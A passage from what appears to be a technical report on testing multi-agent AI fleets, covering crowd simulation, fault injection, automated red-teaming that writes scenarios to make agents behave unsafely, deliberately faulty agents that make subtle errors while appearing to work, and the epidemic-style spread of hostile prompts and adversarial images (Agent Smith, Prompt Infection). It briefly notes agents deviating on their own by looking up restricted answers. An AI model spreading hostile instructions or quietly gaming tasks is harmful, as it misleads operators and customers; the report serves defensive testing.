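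The second phase had 500 students in a simplified stadium. The planners immediately listed what was missing, including aisles, bottlenecks, volunteers and people with disabilities. The third phase added these and grew to 3,000 agents. One planner noticed that crowds collided well before they reached distant exits, and began to reconsider where volunteers should stand. The planners used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers before the ceremony in May 2025.

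For the fourth phase, the researchers attended that ceremony and recorded how the crowd moved. More than half of the attendees were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The simulation had included only students, so the researchers rebuilt it with nearly 13,000 agents, about as many as attended the real event, and gave most students families or groups of friends.

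In each round of the final version, GPT-4.1 picks one of 12 destinations for each agent that is still deciding. Unless the agent is a student who came alone, the model also writes a message to the agent's group. Ordinary code then moves the agents and slows them down in crowds. The model handles only the decisions that depend on language or relationships, which limits the number of model calls.

The planners compared this version with the real ceremony. One said that an ordinary exit took about 20 minutes in both, and the simulation reproduced the congestion on the track. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the researchers had redesigned the simulation after watching the same ceremony. Correctly predicting the next year's crowd would be a better test. There was also no real emergency to compare the simulation with, and frightened people may behave differently.

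In the fifth phase, the planners tested changes. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23% in a severe-weather scenario. Moving the volunteers made little difference, but that result may depend on a rule coded into the simulation. The rule gives a volunteer who meets a group heading for the wrong exit a 50% chance of making it reconsider. If real crowds obey volunteers more often, the volunteers' positions could matter more.

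The planners adopted two proposals. They changed the training so that volunteers would guide distant groups as well as nearby ones during a localised threat, and they wrote different procedures for different kinds of emergency. The proposed new exit went to a feasibility review. Li and colleagues did not test whether any of this made people safer.

The planners also criticized tabletop exercises. One said they would look at a map with the police and decide to send three officers somewhere, without asking how long it would take or what everyone else would be doing. Another said exercises involved "a kind of blank human", with no particular identity, who behaved like everyone else. The participants in the refund exercise have a similar problem when they imagine 3,000 decision agents.

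A company can copy much of this process. It could begin by simulating an ordinary day and comparing the simulated claims, approvals and waiting times with its logs. It would then check the simulation against a different day that the designers haven't seen, and add the frozen database or the hostile message only after that. The company has an advantage over the university because it can run its actual agents, though it still has to simulate the customers.

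Staff who took part in the exercise should also see an early version of the simulation. The planners at Carnegie Mellon didn't mention families when the researchers first asked what the simulation needed. They thought of families after seeing simulated students leave without looking for anyone.

### Software that looks for scenarios

So far, people have chosen all the scenarios. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) describes a way to automate this step. The researchers created 100 agents of eight types, such as finance, food and science agents, with 32 tools among them. In each iteration, the software picks one or more agents at random, and a model writes a scenario meant to elicit unsafe behaviour from them. Another model chooses which agent acts next, for up to ten turns. Several models then score each agent from −2 for catastrophic harm to 2 for very helpful behaviour,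 and the lowest becomes the agent's score. A further model summarises each agent's weaknesses for the model that writes the scenarios. Each experiment runs for 100 iterations.

The researchers compared three ways of instructing the writer. The first gave it no earlier scenarios. The second gave it the agents' past scenarios and scores. The third gave it separate lists of successful and unsuccessful attacks, with instructions to write more like the successful ones. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which at least one agent behaved unsafely, with DeepSeek R1 as the writer.

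| Model behind the agents | No earlier scenarios | Past scenarios and scores | Successes and failures listed separately |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% | 27% | 66% |
| Nova Pro | 50% | 59% | 70% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 87% | 96% | 95% |

The researchers repeated the experiment with a weaker writer, Nova Lite, for a total of eight pairings of writer and target. Separate lists did better than no history in seven, and past scores in five. Some differences are only a few points on 100 scenarios and could be due to chance. All these models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the percentages.

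A search can keep finding the same weakness. When Nova Lite received feedback, its scenarios became more alike, with an average overlap in wording of 0.72 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.60 without feedback. DeepSeek R1's scenarios stayed more varied. It therefore helps to count the different kinds of failure as well as the total. The percentages don't predict how often a fleet will fail in normal use, because the scenarios are written to make it fail.

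In every setup, scenarios with several agents exposed unsafe behaviour more often than those with one. The researchers suggest that agents may behave less safely when they interact. But a scenario counts as unsafe if any agent misbehaves, so adding agents creates more chances for a failure. If three agents each had a 20% chance of misbehaving, independently of the others, the scenario would count as unsafe 49% of the time. A fairer test would compare the group with the same agents working separately on similar tasks.

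SWARM takes a simpler approach. It runs seven human-written scenarios and repeats some of them, changing one setting at a time. One setting controls when the simulator suspends an agent for causing too much harm. Aiersilan and Savitt tried five thresholds from 0.20, the strictest, to 0.80. Estimated harm was lowest at 0.35, whereas people in a tabletop exercise might well have expected it to be lowest at the strictest threshold. The 0.20 threshold led to about as much estimated harm as 0.50 and only about a quarter of the total benefit to the group.

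For the refund fleet, a search could vary the wording of the hostile message, the size of the surge, and the time between the message and the surge. It could rank the runs by the amount of money wrongly paid out, as shown in the bank's records, so the ranking would not depend on a model's opinion of what counts as unsafe.

### Models as players

The simulation also has to fill the roles of the finance director and the engineer. A rule such as "pause payments after 30 minutes" is easy to repeat, but it leaves out how people might argue or change their minds. Language models could play these roles instead, and war-game researchers have compared the models' choices with those of people.

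In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave models and human experts a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' choices became more or less aggressive depending on whether they simulated a discussion between the players or stated the team's actions directly. The simulated players barely engaged with each other in discussion, and giving them different backgrounds did not reproduce the differences between real people. This is a serious weakness if the simulation is meant to show how a lawyer and an engineer would disagree.

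Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have not clearly solved the problem. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with business students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have produced 17% to 33% agreement.

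But the fall may have occurred because the students heard the results of the first round before they chose again, while the published prompt told the models to give their choices for both rounds in one answer. The students weren't experts, and another group of students might also have disagreed with them. The study gives little reason to trust a model's prediction of what a particular team will do, but it doesn't show that the models' choices were worse than the students'.

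The choice of model also matters. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated game where players could cooperate or betray each other. Google's Gemini took advantage of cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them badly. If one model plays the whole management team, a simulation may mostly reveal that model's habits. The shop could use several models to look for responses nobody has considered, and use the tabletop exercise to find out what its own staff would do.

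### Models as judges

Someone also has to decide whether each action worked, which in a tabletop exercise is the facilitator's job. Stephen Downes-Martin, a war-gaming expert whom Epstein cites, calls the facilitator the dominant player, because whoever rules on the moves determines what everyone else sees happen. When a model is used instead, its tendencies affect every result.

Epstein tested this on 378 logged actions from nine computer-run games. For each action, a player stated its chance of success, a referee turned this into a target, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept every action and roll the same and changed only the referee. In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance. The written rules set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so a roll of 10 succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to use its own judgement, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the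 same roll failed.

Models were far more consistent when they started from a rule. Epstein had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 judge the same actions again. The models changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when they began with the rulebook's target and could adjust it, compared with 14% to 16% when they set the target themselves. The share of outcomes that changed was only about three percentage points higher when the other model judged the actions the second time than when the same model did, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference.

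An overall success rate can hide changes in individual outcomes. A panel of four models disagreed with the rulebook on 40 actions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, but the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. The panel's members could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

This matters more when fewer rulings support a conclusion. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every rerun changed how often it appeared. Another rested on 190 and changed in only one game of one rerun. Epstein did not compare the models with human referees, so the results show how consistent the models were but not whether they were right. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* includes a human check, in which one of its authors agreed with 90.7% of the judges' decisions. The author reviewed the judges' scores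 and reasons, which may have made agreement more likely.

The refund simulation can avoid most of this trouble because software can count duplicate payments and late claims. It might still need a model to judge whether agents' replies misled customers. The shop should give the judge a written standard, require a reason for any departure from it, and have staff check a sample of the verdicts. The shop should also run the judge twice on the same log to see how many verdicts change, since 15% did for the freer referees. The second run takes little extra compute because the agents don't have to run again.

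## What happens when agents, messages or tools fail?

A fault usually ruins a task when it cuts off the agent making the decision from information it can't get elsewhere. The faults most likely to go unnoticed are those that leave a message readable but incomplete. Researchers found both patterns by running small teams of agents thousands of times and deliberately breaking something in each run.

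### How to inject a fault

Suppose the refund shop wants to know what its agents do when a message loses part of its content. The tester first chooses a fault and an injection point, the place where the testing software causes the fault. Here the software could intercept a claim between an intake agent and a decision agent and delete the line saying that the customer still has the goods. The agents' own code and instructions stay the same.

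There are at least five places to inject a fault.

| Injection point | Example of a fault | In the refund fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | An agent stops halfway through its work | A decision agent crashes after reading a claim |
| Message | Part of the content goes missing | A claim arrives without the line about the goods |
| Model call | The model returns an empty reply | A decision agent gets no answer about a claim |
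| Tool | A tool returns the wrong data | The order search returns another customer's order |
| Memory | An old version replaces the current one | The shared notes go back to last year's refund policy |

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a tool time out, or make a model call fail. It can't inject memory faults. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes message faults in a broader catalogue of what can go wrong in a team of agents.

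Testers have to inject faults at a point that suits their question. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted the network beneath their agents in 3,600 runs, and 36% of those runs showed no recorded effect on the agents' messages. Damaging a message's data packets never led an agent to accept a damaged message, probably because networks check packets and resend bad ones. Testers who want to study garbled messages therefore have to change the messages themselves.

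The tester then runs a matched clean copy, with the same task, model and topology but no fault. The messages should still pass through the injection software, in case the software itself affects the agents. Without a clean copy, the tester would blame the fault for tasks that the agents would have failed anyway.

One fault-free run may not be enough for comparison, because agents vary from run to run. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents. Runs took 48 seconds longer on average, which they attribute to the delay spreading through later steps. But the median increase was only 14 seconds, so a few very slow runs must have pulled up the average, and some of those might have been slow even without the fault. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how much the time normally varies.

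The tester also has to confirm that each fault reached its target. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faults in their main experiment, but 318 never reached their target, and the researchers excluded those runs. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), 12% of the runs that should have had faults had none, sometimes because the agent never used a tool. The average score fell by 60% with those runs included and by 67% without them.

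Some faults take effect but are hard to detect. *When Agentic Executions Fail* describes adding about 15 seconds to one agent's wait for another. The measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower, because the second agent's own work took a different amount of time in each run.

Once the fault has occurred, the tester traces its effects through a log of every message, tool call and model call. The clean copy's log makes this easier. *When Agentic Executions Fail* tests whether models can identify a fault from a log with all signs of the injection removed. DeepSeek-v4-pro chose the correct fault from ten options in only 24.8% of cases. Giving models the clean log as well raised the detection rate for one fault, an oversized response, by up to 55 percentage points, but it didn't solve the hardest case, in which a safety check lets through a request it should block.

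Finally, the tester scores the result. Zhou and colleagues take only the tasks that the clean copy completed and calculate the share that failed with the fault. If the refund fleet normally handles 80 of 100 claims correctly, and the missing line makes it mishandle 60 of those 80, the loss is 75%. The other 20 claims don't count because the fleet would have mishandled them anyway.

### Lost and damaged messages

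Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models in three team structures, with more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and fixing software. In the chain, a planner instructed a worker, the worker sent its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passed it to an agent that made the final decision. In the hierarchy, a supervisor instructed the worker and judged the evidence itself. The "flat" team was the same as the chain, except that the worker also sent its evidence straight to the deciding agent. The label is unusual, since a flat group normally has nobody in charge.

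In some runs of the main experiment, the worker's instructions never arrived. In others, the worker's evidence was missing, late or incomplete, contained something false, or was replaced by an old message. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task.

| Topology | Tasks completed despite a fault | Loss among tasks that the clean copy completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chain | 3.3% | 96.5–97.2% |
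| Hierarchy | 3.2% | 96.5–97.2% |
| "Flat" (chain plus a second route) | 53.0% | 36.8–61.6% |

The ranges cover the three models. The 80.2% is an average over three very different topologies, so it is a poor estimate for any one fleet. It also doesn't measure how often a fleet fails in normal use, because the researchers put a fault in a critical place in every run. Their scoring was strict enough that, on some tasks, a correct answer counted as a failure if the evidence for it hadn't arrived.

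The flat team's lead also depends heavily on where the faults were. Five of the six kinds of fault hit the evidence on its way from the worker to the next agent, just after the second route branches off. When the evidence went missing there, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than either other topology's. When a fault hit the worker's instructions or the data its tools returned, the difference was less than 0.7 points, because the second route can't help if the worker has nothing correct to send.

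An agent can also recover lost information by calling a tool again. In one comparison on the administration tasks, DeepSeek teams arranged as chains or hierarchies lost a tool's response in 110 runs. In 82 of these runs, the team got the table it needed from a later tool call, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the same teams lost the worker's final evidence, none of them used a tool again and none succeeded.

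The most harmful fault varied with the task. In flat teams fixing software, false content caused 3.1% of runs to fail, while missing content caused all of them to fail. In shopping tasks, false content caused 99.6% to fail and missing content 53.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to differences in how each task uses the evidence, so companies have good reason to run these tests on their own work instead of relying on a published ranking of faults.

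Changing the model made much less difference than changing the topology. Across 1,408 matched cases, switching models fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat team fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. But all three models are fairly small or inexpensive, so a much stronger one might have done better, for instance by detecting the gap and requesting the evidence again.

### Silent failures

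Of the 8,335 failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning they showed no immediate sign of trouble. This share varied greatly between faults.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---:|
| Evidence arrives with some content missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrives with false content | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives instead | 10.0% |
| Instructions never arrive | 2.3% |
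| Evidence never arrives, or arrives too late | 0% |

If a message doesn't arrive, the next agent has nothing to work with, and the software usually detects the failure. A message that arrives with required fields missing still looks normal, and in one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the verifier accepted a message that was missing three.

A second route does little to reduce silent failures. Among runs with complete records, 94.6% failed in chains and 32.1% failed in flat teams, but the share that failed silently was almost the same, at 17.6% and 16.6%. Silent failures made up more than half of the flat teams' failures. A company that adds a second route could see far fewer alarms but still issue almost as many wrong refunds without noticing.

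Other tests that injected faults at different points have found the same pattern. In *AgentCheck*, agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests for each fault that stopped a tool from working, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each fault that corrupted the tool's data. AgentChaos (2026) is a program that injects faults into the connection between agents and their models. In tests of 65 fault settings on five agent systems and four models, the success rate fell by up to 50 percentage points. Empty and cut-off replies spread silently, so they did more harm than faults that looked more severe. Diagnosis accuracy for cut-off replies was only 4.3%.

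### Agents that make mistakes

The failures so far have mostly happened between agents, after a worker did its job correctly. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead made one agent in each team unreliable without telling the others. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job, or changed its messages directly, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines.

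The tests used six existing systems of two to five agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging other models' answers. Hierarchies lost 5.5% of their performance, flat groups 10.5% and chains 23.7%.

This result may not contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose hierarchies did as badly as their chains, because the two studies introduced different failures and their hierarchies gave the deciding agent different information.

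| | Zhou and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Mostly, correct evidence is lost or damaged on the way | One agent makes mistakes |
| Most resilient topology | "Flat" | Hierarchy |
| What the deciding agent can still use there | An undamaged copy of the worker's evidence | Other agents' answers to the same question |

In one of Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, two agents debate a question and a third judges the debate. If one debater is wrong, the judge can still choose the other's answer. The supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy has one worker, so it has no alternative when that worker's evidence goes missing.

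The deciding agent therefore needs another source that the fault hasn't affected. A second copy of a message is enough if the fault is in delivery, but it repeats any mistake the sending agent made, so catching those mistakes requires another agent to do the work independently. The refund shop could send each claim summary by two routes to guard against lost messages, but if an intake agent misreads a customer's complaint, both copies will be wrong. A second agent would have to read the complaint to catch the error.

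Huang and colleagues' ranking of topologies is less certain than this explanation. They tested only two systems of each type, and these differed in their instructions and methods as well as their topology. Both hierarchies ran all four tasks, but one chain and one flat group ran only the programming task, on which faults did the most damage. This may have widened the gap between the hierarchies and the other systems.

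A faulty agent at the top can do more damage than one lower down. In MetaGPT, a chain of agents modelled on a software company, the programming score was 26.8 out of 100 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In Camel, a two-agent system, the score was 29.3 when the assistant was faulty and 25.3 when the agent instructing it was faulty.

Obvious mistakes sometimes did less harm than subtle ones. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of bad lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did better, because other agents noticed and asked for corrections. In one case, an agent fixing an injected error also fixed a real one that was already there. But a comment saying the bug had been fixed was enough to make agents accept bad code. A test that injects only gross errors could therefore make a fleet look safer than it is.

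### Tools that stop working

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through MCP, so that they could inject faults in realistic proportions. A model sorted the discussions by type of failure. In the resulting mixture, 71% of the faults were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed data, and the rest were delays or missing responses. About 91% were permanent, meaning the tool kept failing until somebody repaired it.

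They then gave single agents 25 tasks, using two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model and three agent frameworks (the software that runs an agent's loop). With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But depending on the model and framework, 88% to 97% of runs still finished, compared with 95% to 100% without faults, so a dashboard that counts finished runs would have shown little of this drop.

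Some agents answered from memory. In one run, an agent did a set of unit conversions without using the conversion tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the request. Its answers may well have been right, but a refund agent that guesses the contents of an order record could be badly wrong. Agents also answered from memory in a few runs without faults, so the faults were not the main cause.

The 120-billion-parameter model kept no more of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter one. The estimate is imprecise and covers only one family of models, so a modest advantage for larger models is still possible. The frameworks seemed to respond differently to failures. One tended to try a different tool, while the other two more often stopped using tools. But the first also used tools more and encountered about 8.6 faults per run, compared with roughly two for the others, so the experiment couldn't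 cleanly separate the effect of error handling from luck.

These faults were harsh by design. People rarely file a report about a tool that fails once and then works, so public discussions overrepresent permanent faults. Gupta injected milder faults in *ReliabilityBench*, and the agents did much better. They completed 98.75% of runs when tools sometimes timed out and 93.75% when tools sometimes refused requests because they had received too many. Gupta describes agents abandoning a task after such a refusal instead of trying again later. But each fault was tested in only 80 runs, so the difference is four runs.

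### Retries and duplicate actions

Retrying is the obvious response to a temporary fault. In Gupta's tests, simple agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). Agents that stopped to reflect on their failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) and used more tool calls. The difference could be due to chance, but these results give no reason to add a reflection step. Retrying does not help either kind of agent with a permanent fault.

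Zhou and colleagues tested resending lost messages and discarding duplicates together. This raised success from 0% to 100% in their tests with lost and duplicated messages, but did little when evidence was damaged, because the damaged message had already arrived.

Retries are riskier when an agent is changing something. Suppose a payment agent tells the bank to refund $40 and the connection drops before the bank confirms. If the bank has already paid, trying again may pay the customer twice. If it hasn't, assuming success leaves the customer without a refund.

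In tests with simulated support tickets, alerts and case records, Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, made the software crash or receive the same request again at chosen moments. A separate record showed what had actually happened. Simple setups repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials, while a version with full safeguards repeated it in none. Those safeguards include giving every action a fixed identifier, so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore a repeat. This makes the action idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

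An agent can avoid duplicating an action and still not know whether the action took place. Xu removed one safeguard, a step that checks the receiving system's records after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software couldn't determine whether it had taken place. The refund shop would need both an identifier for each refund and a way to ask the bank which refunds it has paid.

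The full safeguards cut the number of actions per second to about a seventh of the simplest setup's. A real fleet would probably slow down less, because it spends much of its time waiting for model replies, whereas Xu replayed recorded ones. Measuring the slowdown before a surge in claims would still be sensible.

### Checking the evidence

Damaged evidence needs a different protection. Zhou and colleagues had the software check that the required information was present and consistent, and fetch it again if it wasn't. With evidence that had lost some of its content, success rose from 55.6% to 100% in their main test of protections. Of 106 failures in that test, resending and removing duplicates rescued 68% and checking the evidence rescued the other 32%, with no overlap, so a fleet that faces both kinds of fault needs both protections.

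The check works only if the second attempt arrives undamaged. In a set of 18 runs, a chain with both protections completed every task when the fault damaged only the first delivery, and none when it damaged the replacement too. The flat team completed all 18 in both cases because it had another route, but completed none once the fault reached that route as well. AgentChaos similarly found that a recurring fault can cancel out the advantages of a better design.

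A check is useful even when the final result looks fine. In one test, flat teams without protection completed every task, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted bad evidence. The second route had hidden the mistake. If that route later failed, the shop would discover a problem that had been there for months.

Zhou and colleagues fetched information again only after a failed check, rather than fetching everything twice as a precaution. This saved 13% to 15% of web requests in clean runs without lowering the success rate.

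### Challenges, inspectors and replacements

Huang and colleagues tried two protections against an agent that makes mistakes. One added a line to every agent's instructions telling it to challenge the work it received. The other added an inspector, an extra agent that read every message and corrected errors. The table shows the programming scores of a three-agent chain.

| | No protection | Challenges | Inspector | Both |
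|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No faults | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Agent with faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors added to messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Both together recovered 96.4% of the loss from faulty instructions. Challenges alone recovered most of it, which is encouraging because they need no extra agent. They may have worked partly because every agent used the same model, so the tester probably knew enough about programming to correct the programmer. Sharing a model may also give the agents the same blind spots, which this experiment couldn't reveal because the researchers had added the mistakes deliberately.

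Meiklejohn (2026) argues in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that rewriting instructions can fix a badly described role but doesn't help when agents misjudge what information other agents need. Those failures call for changes to the team's structure. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes giving more weight to messages from agents that seem reliable, using a measure of each agent's confidence, though this could fail when an agent is confidently wrong.

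Challenges and inspections also depend on having something to correct. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) tested the combination against crashed agents, scrambled instructions and scrambled outputs, first separately and then all together. They compared it with their own system, in which other agents review each agent's work against the requirements of its role. If an agent doesn't answer in time or keeps failing its reviews, a new agent with a revised role description replaces it. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed using GPT-4.1 mini.

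| Task | Challenges and inspector, no faults | Same, all three faults | Review and replacement, no faults | Same, all three faults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Desktop software | 68% | 2% | 75% | 66% |
| Web software | 45% | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Research using tools | 30% | 4% | 33% | 24% |
| Science questions | 65% | 16% | 68% | 61% |

Crashes caused much of the loss in accuracy. On desktop software, using challenges and an inspector kept accuracy at 47% when the only fault was scrambled outputs, but at just 4% when agents crashed. An inspector can correct a bad message, but it can't do the work of an agent that has crashed.

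Combining the faults also did somewhat more damage than the separate results would suggest. On the science questions, the team with an inspector kept 54% of its normal accuracy with crashes alone, 80% with scrambled instructions and 79% with scrambled outputs. If the three faults had acted independently, the team would have kept about 34% of its accuracy (0.54 × 0.80 × 0.79) and answered roughly 22% of the questions correctly. With all three combined, it answered 16% correctly. AgentChaos's developers also report that combining faults in the content of replies increases the damage.

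Lee and colleagues then removed parts of their system on the web software task. Reviews by other agents detect an agent that is working badly, which is then replaced. With all three faults, accuracy fell from 50% to 18% without reviews, to 4% without replacement, and to zero without either. The complete system cost $0.17 per task, compared with $0.20 for challenges and an inspector. It also took about half as long, partly because more of its agents worked at the same time.

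The developers ran these tests on their own system, and results from small teams of agents may not predict how a fleet of thousands behaves. The system also assumes that the monitoring software and the agent that creates replacements never fail. A company that adopts a similar system should inject faults into both, for example by crashing a decision agent while the agent that creates replacements is down.

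## How does a hostile input spread from one agent to others?

A hostile input spreads through a fleet if each agent that adopts it passes it, on average, to more than one other agent before anyone corrects the problem. If the average is lower, the input reaches a few agents and dies out. A lost message or a broken tool usually damages only the task at hand, but a hostile message can spread without further help from the attacker because agents read each other's text and often act on it.

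### The epidemic model

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, borrow a model from the study of disease. They work at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. In a simple version of their model, an agent adopts a hostile instruction when it acts on it and passes it on. R is the average number of new adopters that one affected agent produces while almost all the others are still unaffected:

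R = contacts per hour × chance of adoption at each contact × hours until correction

Suppose an affected agent sends work or notes to five others an hour, each recipient has a 40% chance of adopting the instruction, and the operator resets the affected agent after an hour. Then R = 5 × 0.4 × 1 = 2. On average, one affected agent leads to two more, which lead to four, and so on.

Growth slows once many of the agents have already adopted the instruction. A standard formula from epidemiology gives the share of the fleet, z, that a large outbreak reaches in the end. Each affected agent passes the instruction on convincingly R times, to agents picked at random, so by the end the average agent has received it R × z times. The chance that an agent never received it is e^(−Rz), and the agents that never received it are the remaining 1 − z of the fleet. Therefore

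z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

For R = 2, the solution is about 0.80, or 80 agents out of 100 and 8,000 out of 10,000. If contacts happen at random, about one in five hostile messages dies out early because the first few affected agents convince no others before their reset.

If the agents are more resistant and the chance of adoption is 0.1, R is 0.5. The first affected agent then leads on average to half an agent, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, for an average total of two agents, including the first, however large the fleet is.

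| | Contacts an hour | Chance of adoption | Hours until correction | R | Share reached by a large outbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| Slower correction | 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| Fewer contacts | 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 31% |
| More resistant agents | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | Outbreaks die out |
| Faster correction | 5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Outbreaks die out |

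In this example, correcting agents within 15 minutes lowers R as much as making them four times as resistant. Because the three factors multiply, halving each one lowers R from 2 to 0.25.

### Why larger fleets have more outbreaks

An outbreak starts with one affected agent. An attacker can compromise that agent, but it can also start behaving unsafely on its own, for example by looking up restricted answers when a task is too hard. Suppose this happens once per 10,000 agent-days. A fleet of 100 agents then produces one such deviation every 100 days on average, while a fleet of 10,000 produces one a day. A month-long trial of the smaller fleet has only about a 26% chance of including at least one.

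The damage also depends on R. If R is 0.5, each deviation affects two agents on average, so the larger fleet, with 100 times as many agents, has 100 times as many affected. If R is 2, four deviations in five grow into large outbreaks. The smaller fleet then averages 0.64 affected agents a day and the larger one 6,400, which is 10,000 times as many. This assumes that agents become vulnerable again before the next deviation. A company that multiplied its results from a 100-agent pilot by 100 would badly underestimate the damage if R were above 1.

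### Where the model breaks down

The formula for z assumes that every agent is equally likely to contact every other, which is rarely true of real fleets. Suppose a supervisor and each of its 99 workers send each other one message an hour, with a 40% chance of adoption per contact and an hour until correction. An affected worker has a 40% chance of convincing the supervisor, which would then convince about 39 of the other 98 workers. Averaging across the fleet hides this risk, because the average agent has only 1.98 contacts an hour, which gives an R of 0.79 and suggests that outbreaks should die out. For fleets with several kinds of agent, Wu and colleagues replace the single average with a matrix showing, for each kind of affected agent, how many agents of each kind it would convert.

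A shared file breaks the assumption in another way. In the refund exercise, a hostile note misled four of the 30 decision agents. Nobody treats a refund decision as an instruction, so those four passed nothing on, and R was zero for each of them. In the larger shop, the same note would still mislead about 400 of 3,000 agents because they all read the same file. Restricting who can write to that file would help more than lowering R.

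The formula also assumes identical agents. Suppose half the fleet runs on a model that never adopts the instruction and the other half on one that adopts it 80% of the time. The average adoption rate is still 40% and R is still 2, but a large outbreak now reaches about 40% of the fleet instead of 80%. Using two models therefore limits the damage if they don't share a weakness.

Another assumption is that a corrected agent doesn't adopt the instruction again. Wu and colleagues don't assume this, because a reset agent may well read the same message again. If agents have no lasting resistance, the share of affected agents in a fleet with an R of 2 settles at 1 − 1/R, or half, and the fleet doesn't recover on its own.

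An agent may also become more likely to adopt a hostile input as more of the other agents adopt it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that pressure to conform could trap groups of individually well-behaved agents in a harmful position, where they remained after the manipulation stopped. For such a fleet, an estimate of R from the first few contacts would be too low.

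### The first experiments

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early simulation. Its agents talked in random pairs, and each kept a small album of images from past conversations. The researchers put one specially altered image in one agent's album. After 24 rounds of conversation, about 98% of the 256 agents were producing the attacker's chosen output. Reducing the album size from ten images to two made old images, including the altered one, drop out sooner, and lowered the share of agents affected after 16 rounds from 78% to 54%.

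They also calculated how the time to spread through a fleet depends on its size. If every contact succeeds and no agent recovers, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. By the same formula, a fleet of 10,000 would last about nine rounds longer than a fleet of 100. An operator who relies on a person to notice the problem therefore gets little extra time from a bigger fleet.

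In the paper's famous run with a million agents, the image affected nearly all of them before round 32. To save computing power, the researchers started with the image in 1,024 agents, so the run skipped the early rounds, when an outbreak is most likely to fail. The agents also used LLaVA-1.5, a small model that is now very old. Ordinary hostile text, tested for comparison, affected none of the 256 agents.

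*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulated the spread of a hostile message through towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs. The message reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in the largest after about 10.7. Reaching five times as many agents took little more than twice as long, roughly as the theory predicts. But the message spread this way only when it had an advantage in the agents' memory systems that made them recall it more often. Without that advantage, the number of affected agents soon fell to zero.

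In a separate test, Lee and Tiwari arranged agents in a chain. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation than when every agent saw all of it. That is a fairly small benefit, and the restriction could also make the agents worse at their jobs.

### How readily agents continue unsafe work

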